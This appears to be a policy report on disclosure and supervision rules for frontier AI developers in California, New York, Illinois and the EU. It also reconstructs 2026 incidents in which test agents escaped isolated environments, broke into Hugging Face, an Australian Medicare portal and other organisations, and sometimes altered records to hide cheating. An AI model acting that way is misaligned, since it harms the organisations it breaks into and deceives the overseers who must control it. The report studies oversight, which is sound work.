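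Investors apparently expected managers to waste or take less of their money once managers had to account for it. This is fairly strong evidence that disclosure can change companies, but it measures only the benefit to shareholders. If a factory saves money by polluting a river, its owner can publish honest accounts and the share price can still rise. Enforcement also seems to affect how much investors benefit. Guha and colleagues cite research which found that international accounting rules brought benefits mainly in places that tightened enforcement at the same time.

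### The general case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider called mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure" in 2011. They think lawmakers like it because it costs the government little and offends hardly anyone, so each scandal produces another disclosure law. Each law may look sensible alone, but together they produce far more disclosures than anyone could read. People who do read them often lack the background to use the information, and many would rather have somebody else decide. Simplifying the forms helps less than its supporters hope, because the choice itself is still complicated. Lawmakers who have passed a disclosure law may also feel that they have dealt with the problem.

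*Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, a reply to them, argues that the test of a disclosure law's success should depend on its aim. Some disclosures are meant to help people choose among existing products, and others to make sellers improve their products. The second kind can succeed even if most people never read them, as the chemical companies' early promises suggest.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue persuasively that mandatory disclosure fails borrowers, patients and people who click through terms of service. Their argument is weaker for a frontier developer's safety documents, which need only a few dozen expert readers. Those readers will exist, but it is less clear what they could do about what they read.

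### Who could act on a published safety framework?

California already makes large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but customers are unlikely to choose a developer based on it. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant protects himself, but if a business helps prevent a catastrophe by switching to a safer AI developer, almost all of the benefit goes to others. The business will care more about whether the model leaks its data.

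Investors would care about a danger that could cost the company $1 billion, but because of the judgment-proof problem, they have little reason to care about harm beyond what the company could pay.

Insurers that covered a developer would have better reason to read its framework closely, but a framework mostly describes what a company intends to do. Insurers can privately demand the inside information they need from any company that applies for cover.

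Employees can compare the framework with what the company does. A published promise also gives the safety team something to cite when a colleague wants to skip a test. Fung and colleagues note that environmental and safety managers sometimes use compulsory disclosure to win support for improvements they had sought for years. An employee who reports a broken promise outside the company needs legal protection, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends.

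Rivals might copy a good safeguard that a developer discloses. They might also learn that everyone else tests less than they do, and cut back. Guha and colleagues mention a study of petrol stations in which requiring owners to publish prices weakened competition by making it easier for them to coordinate.

The record on toxic chemicals and mortgages suggests that legislators and officials are the most promising readers of developers' disclosures. An attorney general could sue a developer for deception if it ignored its own framework, and a legislator could cite several weak frameworks to argue for minimum standards. But a developer can rewrite its framework much faster than a legislature can pass a law, which may take years.

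### How much developers publish now

In theory, competition could make disclosure laws unnecessary. If customers can easily check companies' claims, the safest company will publish its record, the next safest will follow so that nobody mistakes it for the worst, and eventually customers will assume that any company that publishes nothing has a bad record. Restaurant grading in Los Angeles offers some support for this. Hygiene improved nearly as much where restaurants could choose whether to display their grade as where display was mandatory, though Jin and Leslie caution that owners may have expected it to become mandatory soon.

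AI developers have not behaved this way. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers help to run, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score was about 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power and what happens once people use their models.

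Because the researchers changed some of the questions and added new companies, the drop is only weak evidence that the same developers now publish less. The spread between 14 and 95 is more informative because it suggests that companies can stay silent with few consequences. The index predates SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It also measures openness rather than safety, so a developer could score well by describing inadequate tests in full.

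### An expert reader instead of the public

Confidential reporting removes the weakest steps between publication and response, because it doesn't depend on customers noticing what a developer discloses. The developer reports to officials whose job is to read the report and who can ask questions until they understand it. The developer pays attention to these officials because they can order changes or at least create difficulties for it.

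If Calder, the hypothetical developer discussed earlier, had published its weekly count of flagged actions by AI agents, a newspaper might have reported the sudden fall as good news, even though it made Calder's supervisors suspicious.

When a report is kept secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials read it, understood it or acted on it. Fung and colleagues recall that for decades most of the information American companies gave the government stayed scattered in its files. Independent researchers also cannot find flaws in a safety test they have never seen. It makes sense to publish information when outsiders could use it, and to keep it confidential when publication would help attackers, encourage a race between developers or discourage companies from looking for problems.

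| Information | Audience | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test results for released models | Public, without details that would help an attacker | Researchers can criticise the methods and customers can compare models |
| Serious incidents | Both | Officials need the facts at once, and other developers need the lessons |
| Internal deployment | Mostly the regulator | Outsiders can neither check the details nor do much about them |
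| Automation of research | Both | Legislators need to see the trend, but the details would help rivals |
| Security measures | Regulator | A list of defences is useful to a thief |

Guha and colleagues favour publishing how a system performs over how the developer built it, because researchers still cannot reliably predict a model's behaviour from its training data. Some details of tests should stay private. If a developer finds that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the public needs the conclusion but not the transcript. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), whose two authors had disagreed over SB 1047, goes further and proposes that developers publish their safety cases with sensitive parts removed. A safety case sets out a developer's reasons for thinking that a model will not cause a catastrophe. Scientists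 could criticise the published cases, but no regulator would have to approve them.

A developer should report a serious incident to the regulator within days, even if it does not yet know the cause, and publish an account once it has fixed the weakness. Near misses are harder to publish, because if each one appeared under the company's name, the developer that looked hardest for them would seem the most dangerous, and others would learn to look less. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, which summarises a paper led by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, suggests removing the names from damaging reports. But with only about five frontier developers, readers could often guess which one was involved. A regulator might do better to publish an annual summary that combines near misses from all of them.

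The US Food and Drug Administration's public database of side effects is a useful model for tracking harms from AI after release. Bommasani and colleagues point out that existing agencies might already have the power to deal with many of the problems that a similar system for AI uncovers.

Information about internal deployment is most useful to the regulator, but the Foundation for American Innovation's proposal objects to keeping it from the public entirely. It warns that companies could build systems of world-changing ability known only to themselves and a few senior officials, and argues that such secrecy is incompatible with republican government. It recommends announcing that a developer has reached a major new capability without revealing how, and possibly without naming the developer. This exception seems sensible, since it tells voters what they most need to know and gives rivals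 little technical help.

Automation of research means the share of a developer's own research that its AI systems carry out. A rapid rise could be an early sign that progress is about to accelerate, so publishing the figure every quarter would help legislators judge how long they have to act. But a developer might inflate its figure to impress investors or understate it to avoid regulation, and rivals might speed up in response to a high figure. The regulator should therefore define how the share is measured and inspect the underlying records.

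Security is the clearest case for confidentiality, although an outside auditor could publish a verdict without the details.

### Checking what companies report

Guha and colleagues argue that a disclosure works best when its readers can understand it, act on it and verify it. Having expert officials as readers solves much of the problem of understanding, and legal powers let them act, but verification takes people and money.

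When regulators don't check disclosures, they have to rely on companies to report accurately. The US Food and Drug Administration gave up random testing of food products, and in 1994 congressional auditors concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry. Regulators of frontier AI would have far fewer companies to check, but each report would be much harder to verify. Calder's supervisors, for instance, needed its logs and a rerun of its monitor to learn what the weekly count had missed.

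Companies can also leave things out without lying. A 2020 presidential order required federal agencies to publish lists of how they used AI. At most half of the agencies shown to use AI published one, and Customs and Border Protection decided that its facial scanning did not count as AI. A developer could similarly decide that an embarrassing event was not an incident, or that an unreleased model used by 200 engineers was still only being tested. The regulator would have to write the definitions, settle disputes about them and revise them as the technology changed.

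Officials don't need to check every report to deter lying. If a false report would save a developer $5 million, and officials properly check one report in ten and always find the lie when they do, a fine above $50 million makes lying unprofitable. If proper checks find only half of the lies, the fine has to exceed $100 million. IAPS proposes penalties for negligent as well as deliberate misreporting, so a company could not escape a penalty by failing to ask its own staff. Approved independent auditors could do some of the checking. IAPS also recommends funding agencies to analyse and protect the information they receive, and giving some legal protection to companies that report.

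For a voluntary system, IAPS suggests a deposit that developers would get back in instalments as long as they kept reporting in good faith. This could work if the deposit were large, but $10 million would matter little to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and a company with a serious incident to hide would have the strongest reason to forfeit the deposit.

Unverified reports can do harm as well as waste time. Guha and colleagues cite experiments in which advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest felt freer to give biased advice, while the people they advised felt awkward about rejecting it. A developer that had told the government about a danger might likewise feel entitled to run the risk. If a disaster followed, the developer could say that officials had known for months, even if none of them had read the report.

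## What current laws let authorities demand from developers

By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had all passed laws aimed at frontier developers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three state laws share a template, with similar definitions and thresholds. Each state requires certain documents and reports from developers, and its officials have little power to ask for anything else. The EU's AI Office can ask for more, test a model itself and, in serious cases, take it off the market.

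| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500m | Same | Same | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; safety duties normally start at 10^25 operations |
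| What they must publish | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Same | Same, plus redacted audit reports | Summary of training data |
| What they report in confidence | Summaries of risk from internal use, about every three months; serious incidents | Same | Same | Safety documentation; serious incidents |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | Same as New York | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
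| Can officials ask for more? | Only through an investigation | Perhaps, by making rules | Mainly through the auditor | Yes (Article 91) |
| Can officials test models? | No | No | No | Yes (Article 92) |
| Can officials order changes or stop a release? | Not without a court | Not without a court | Not without a court | Yes (Article 93) |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher (Article 101) |

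### California's duty to publish and report

SB 53 lists the subjects that a large developer's safety framework must address but leaves the content to the developer. The framework must describe, for example, how the developer tests for catastrophic capabilities, uses outside evaluators, and protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It must also explain how the developer manages the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight.

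A developer must follow the framework it publishes. If it promises testing by outsiders for every new model, skipping a test breaks the law, though a competitor that never made the promise can legally skip the same test. Developers may redact trade secrets and details whose publication would endanger security, but they must keep the unredacted version for five years.

Developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which mainly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. If nobody is hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion, a developer that loses control of a model has to report it only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls and thereby materially increased the risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. An AI agent could therefore break into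 another company's servers without the developer having to report it.

The office can review what it receives, but SB 53 gives it no right to demand logs or question staff. If the hypothetical developer Calder had left its monitor's new settings out of a quarterly summary, the office could not have made Calder explain them. The attorney general can subpoena documents under more general powers, but would have to open an investigation to do so.

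SB 53 is much closer to enforcement after harm than to supervision. Enforcing it differs from an ordinary lawsuit mainly because a missing report or a broken promise can be a violation, so the state can act before anyone is injured.

### New York's new office

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a less demanding version, much closer to California's law. She signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

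New York's most important addition to California's template is an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, this office implements the Act and can make rules to do so. Large developers must file a statement with the office identifying their owners, and they help fund it.

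The office's rules might specify, for example, what a summary of internal risks must contain, and Calder would then have to mention its monitor. The office may not have the power to demand a kind of information that the Act doesn't mention, and a developer might challenge such a rule in court.

New York will have permanent officials responsible for named companies, which is the start of a standing regulator. But supervision depends on access, and the RAISE Act gives the AI office no right to examine a developer comparable to the right of the department's bank examiners to go through a bank's records. Penalties are also left to the attorney general, who has to seek them in court.

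### Illinois's auditors

Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, a requirement that neither California nor New York has. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, and the developer publishes a redacted version of the auditor's report, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The state's emergency agency must also set up a channel for the public to report incidents.

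An auditor who sees internal records can catch a developer whose practices differ greatly from its published framework, which partly solves the problem of verification. But the audit is annual, so it could come months after a change like Calder's. Developers also choose their auditors, which recalls the steamboat inspectors, whose only income from the job was the owners' fees. And because the auditor mainly checks compliance, a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

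Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* points out. Illinois in effect leaves punishment to the courts and inspection to private auditors, who can tell a developer that it is breaking the law but cannot order it to stop.

### The EU's AI Office

The AI Act's safety duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Providers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties, and a developer that doesn't follow it must show that it complies in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

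The code keeps most safety documents confidential. Signatories send the AI Office their framework and a report on each model, and publish summaries only where these would help assess or reduce systemic risk. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. Unlike SB 53, the code can therefore require a report of a serious cybersecurity breach that injures nobody.

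The AI Office's powers increase in steps:

- Under Article 91, it can request a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if the answers are inadequate, or investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts, and can demand access to the model and even its source code.
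- Under Article 93, it can require the developer to comply with the Act. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Article 101 allows fines for refusing access, giving misleading answers or breaking the underlying rules. A developer with worldwide turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of €1.2 billion.

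This is close to the supervision that Wills proposed, but the AI Office can request information only to assess compliance with the Act, whereas a bank supervisor can ask about anything that looks worrying. The Act also doesn't require a dedicated team for each developer, and there is no licence to revoke. The AI Office can act like a standing supervisor if it asks questions often enough, or like an ordinary investigator if it waits for scandals.

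It may also lack authority over some of the models that matter most. After the summer's incidents, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Lawyers disagree, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. An explanatory recital also exempts models used only internally, under some conditions, but it says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

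A developer's case for the exemption would be strongest if the model had never been released and nobody outside the company used it. The case is weaker for the attack on Hugging Face, because only one of the two OpenAI models involved was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The Commission can also ask how a developer manages the risks of models it already sells, and the developer's answer will often cover its testing and security more generally. But if the AI Office tried to restrict a model that existed only inside a company, it would probably first have to convince a court that the exemption did not apply.

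### What California has done with its powers

California has received reports since January 2026, but the public doesn't yet know how many. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first annual summary of incidents until 2027, and the summary will be anonymized.

California's most prominent action relies on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November, claiming public nuisance and a violation of the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

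In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored signs that its agents had escaped. He also says that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but would not provide details of every incident. He says the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

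OpenAI told CBS News that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on any of this.

The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 doesn't. Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. With two named defendants and 80 incidents, that would come to $400,000 if each incident were one violation. But a court could count every misleading statement, or every person who received one, as a violation, and the total could be much larger.

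Private groups can't seek SB 53's penalties, so they have also turned to the Unfair Competition Law. In November four non-profits, including Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and several later incidents. The law requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property, which could be difficult for organisations whose own systems were not attacked.

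New York and Illinois had nothing to enforce yet, because the main duties under their laws begin in January 2027. New York spent 2026 finalizing the text of its law and giving the new office its legal basis. The office's rules will show how much it intends to do beyond collecting forms.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August, about three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

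The letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. For some AI systems that the office oversees, a company can decline a simple request, but it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. Article 91 requires providers of general-purpose models to supply the information the Commission requests, so the title may not make much difference to their obligation to reply. No company has tested this, because all of them replied to the safety questions, as Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

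On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). On 6 November the Commission took the milder step of sending OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents. Both companies had filed incident reports, but Virkkunen told ECO that the reports did not give her an overall picture.

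According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission therefore asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had affected Europe. It also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. SB 53 gives California's emergency office no power to send a similar letter after reading an unsatisfactory report.

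Bonta went from announcing an investigation to filing a lawsuit in about two months, while the Commission was still asking questions three months after its first requests. But the Commission says it received answers, while Bonta says he mostly didn't. This comparison shows little, because outsiders can't judge the answers and OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. The Commission also hasn't yet shown that it would use its stronger powers against a company that refused to answer.

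### Thresholds that age

Computing thresholds appeal to drafters because a developer can work out before training whether the law will apply. The revenue test spares universities and start-ups most of the paperwork. But a capable model can be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, as o1-mini almost certainly was. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could also train a model far above that level without having to publish a framework, although SB 53 would still require it to report serious incidents.

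From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new Act, and can designate a model below that threshold as posing a systemic risk. This makes the EU's rules less likely to become outdated as the Red Flag Acts did, but it also makes it harder for companies to know in advance whether the safety duties apply to them.

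### Frameworks that companies write themselves

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 a "foundational but limited" regime and questions whether rules centred on disclosure can deal with catastrophic risk. The law's weakness is that developers choose the promises they will be judged by.

In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI may have broken SB 53 by failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, the law is working as intended, since the state can punish a developer for breaking its commitments. But other developers may respond to the dispute by committing to less.

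The drafters of SB 53 had reasons for leaving the content open. The bill adopted key elements of a report by the state's expert working group, which had favoured transparency, and Newsom had already vetoed the stricter SB 1047. Detailed requirements might also have become outdated quickly. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal law.

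According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), New York and Illinois did follow it, and OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it. This is some evidence that a modest law can prepare the way for a stronger one, though OpenAI made the request a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

In the EU, too, the most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained in an open letter that Uuk summarises. They want the EU to be able to check providers' claims about computing power and test results. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support the work.

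### Small offices and small penalties

Using an existing agency is quick and cheap, which helps explain why California and Illinois both chose their emergency management agencies. Illinois's agency at least has experience with nuclear safety, but neither law creates anything like a dedicated team for each developer.

The AI Office is much larger, with more than 125 staff in 2025. Five developers might need about 100 supervisors, but only some of the office's staff work on frontier safety, because the office also promotes AI research, supports European companies and helps apply the rest of the Act.

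The states' penalties are also small for companies of this size. If officials catch one violation in ten, a $1 million penalty deters a developer only from violations worth less than $100,000 to it. That is well below the cost of employing an experienced AI engineer for a year. At the same detection rate, the €1.2 billion fine in the earlier example would deter violations worth up to €120 million. A developer might still obey the state laws to protect its reputation, or because evidence of a violation would help anyone who later sued it.

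## Who learned of the 2026 AI incidents, and when

The incident deadlines in these laws start only when a developer discovers that something has gone wrong. In 2026, developers sometimes took weeks or months to discover that their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When an authority knew | When the public knew | Who found it |
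|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | No report mentioned | 30 July | Anthropic, reviewing old tests |
| OpenAI agents probe Hugging Face | From 13 May | Partly by August, the rest in September | No report mentioned | Partly on 26 August, the rest on 16 September | Partly OpenAI, partly an outside researcher |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September | OpenAI, reviewing old runs |
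| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By about 20 July, from Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |

The table leaves out Google, which reportedly confirmed in September, after a press report, an incident during a May test of its Gemini model.

### Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that agents it was testing for hacking skill had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. The agents reached production servers, credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

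Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion, and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after its monitoring software had raised an alert and the two companies had compared stolen credentials. By then Hugging Face had called the FBI, according to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

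OpenAI therefore told the public within a day of making the connection. But some of its staff had seen warning signs much earlier:

- On 26 May, an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop it.
- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, and took the service offline. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the intrusion began.

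The managers responsible for responding to incidents did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communication with one another. OpenAI later conceded that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Bloomberg). The date on which "OpenAI knew" therefore depends on which people at the company are meant.

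OpenAI's own investigation also missed some of its agents' activity. In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that OpenAI had disclosed part of this activity in August, and that researchers saw no evidence of a breach in May. It also cites two people who said that OpenAI employees learned of the agents' role in the RubyGems incident only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found it.

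### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is the best documented, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from them. An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

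The breach took place early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after searching through billions of old runs, but did not email Services Australia until 10 September. That was 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew. (Counting from 18 June, the date in the United States, gives 84 days, but mixes two time zones.)

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later explained to a parliamentary committee that the company had "wanted to understand more of the facts" first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email.

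The message then took nine days to reach the people who needed it. OpenAI had sent it to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, told Australia's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline. The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of it on 19 September. A reporting law would have to name an office that checks its inbox promptly and knows which agencies to notify.

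Officials were also slow to tell the public. On 18 September, three days after the portal went offline, the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. He may have had good reason, since his team was still checking what the agent had done. But when reporting is confidential, an embarrassed agency can delay disclosure just as an embarrassed company can. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach later that month.

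### Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had told its models they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company.

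In the most serious case, a Claude model obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, malicious code from a test ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations on 27 July and reached two, neither of which had noticed anything. It told the public on 30 July.

Anthropic checked its records two days after OpenAI's announcement, although they had contained the answer for up to three months. This is some of the best evidence for publishing incidents, because a confidential report from OpenAI to a regulator would have prompted that check only if the regulator had passed on the warning.

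Victims do not reliably detect incidents. Hugging Face caught its intruders, but Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic reached did not. OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The table includes only cases that somebody found or admitted, so the usual delay may well be longer than these dates suggest.

### Did anyone have to report?

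California's SB 53 probably did not apply, because nobody was hurt and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local).

The law's provision on models that deceive their developers might have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to alter or erase records to hide their cheating. The law's exception for deliberate provocation might not apply, since the test was designed to provoke hacking, not deception. But the state would have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which seems hard. If the duty did apply, OpenAI had until 4 August to report. The public can't tell whether it did so, because such reports are confidential.

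The European code of practice comes closer to covering these incidents, since it includes serious cybersecurity breaches that injure nobody. But it is unclear whether the EU's rules apply to models in testing, and whether the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic filed met the code's five-day deadline. A report on the Medicare breach would have gone to EU officials, who had no duty to alert the Australian government. Australia had no reporting duty specific to AI incidents, though its government is considering one.

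A longer list of reportable incidents would fix only part of the problem. OpenAI's August proposal for strengthening SB 53 would require developers to monitor for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This amendment is more useful than a longer list because developers can't report incidents they never looked for.

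### What a deadline would have changed

If Australia had required developers to report such breaches within 72 hours of discovery, New York's normal limit, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August instead of 10 September, 26 days sooner. Under a 15-day limit like California's, it would have heard by 27 August, 14 days sooner. Either limit would have helped, because the portal stayed online with a known weakness throughout. But up to 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI knew of the breach, and no reporting deadline would have shortened that delay.

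A deadline would have made even less difference in the other cases, because nearly all of the delay came before discovery. Anthropic told the affected organisations three days after it found the incidents, and OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection.

### What a supervisor could have learned sooner

A supervisor with the powers that Wills proposes would have had several chances to ask about OpenAI's tests. If OpenAI had reported security incidents monthly, officials could have learned in June, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, what its staff saw on 26 May. The best opportunity came between 5 and 7 July, when OpenAI had a formal security incident, evidence that agents had taken over an internal service, and a plan to restart the tests. An official with the power to delay the restart could have asked what the agents had been doing and whether they could do it again.

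That might have prevented the attack, but this judgment relies on hindsight. The on-call staff in June knew more than any supervisor would have, and they saw no need to stop the test. A supervisor who relied on senior managers would have heard a reassuring account from people who did not understand the problem. Asking several people the same question, as bank supervisors do, would have helped if one of them had been on the team that noticed the activity in May.

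Direct access to logs would not have been enough. OpenAI's review covers around 50 petabytes of data, uses about 7,000 dedicated processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, the hypothetical regulator with an annual budget of $45 million would run out of money within 90 days. It would have to order the developer to search the logs, then check samples and question the results.

Anthropic's search shows that a narrower question can take much less work to answer. A supervisor that learned in late May of agents reaching the internet from OpenAI's tests could have asked every other developer whether the same thing had happened to them. Anthropic needed a day to find its incidents in July, so it might have found those from April in early June. It could then have fixed its tests before any later intrusions. Officials could have asked the question without understanding how the agents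 got out, as long as they recognised that other developers might have the same problem.

### What investigators and legislators have produced

The US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry during the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). It sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, three months after the attack on Hugging Face, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports. In the subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, the commission asked about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. It also plans to question executives under oath.

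The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when a cybersecurity test results in a hack. That would be a significant change, but his suggestion is not a commission ruling, and no charge or settlement has become public. The subpoenas may still produce internal records that the companies have left out of their own accounts.

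Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face breach. Congressional committees can compel testimony and embarrass a company, but unlike the court in California's lawsuit, they cannot fine it or order it to change its tests.

Australia's parliament got answers faster. Kwon flew to Sydney on 6 October, 26 days after OpenAI's email, and opened his evidence with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Sam Altman had declined to attend. Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify victims immediately and review its agents' tests back to November 2025. OpenAI had already told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, and Kwon said he would support mandatory disclosure. The Australian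 government has set up a task force and wants to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The emails that revealed the government's own delays came out only because Senator Fatima Payman requested them.

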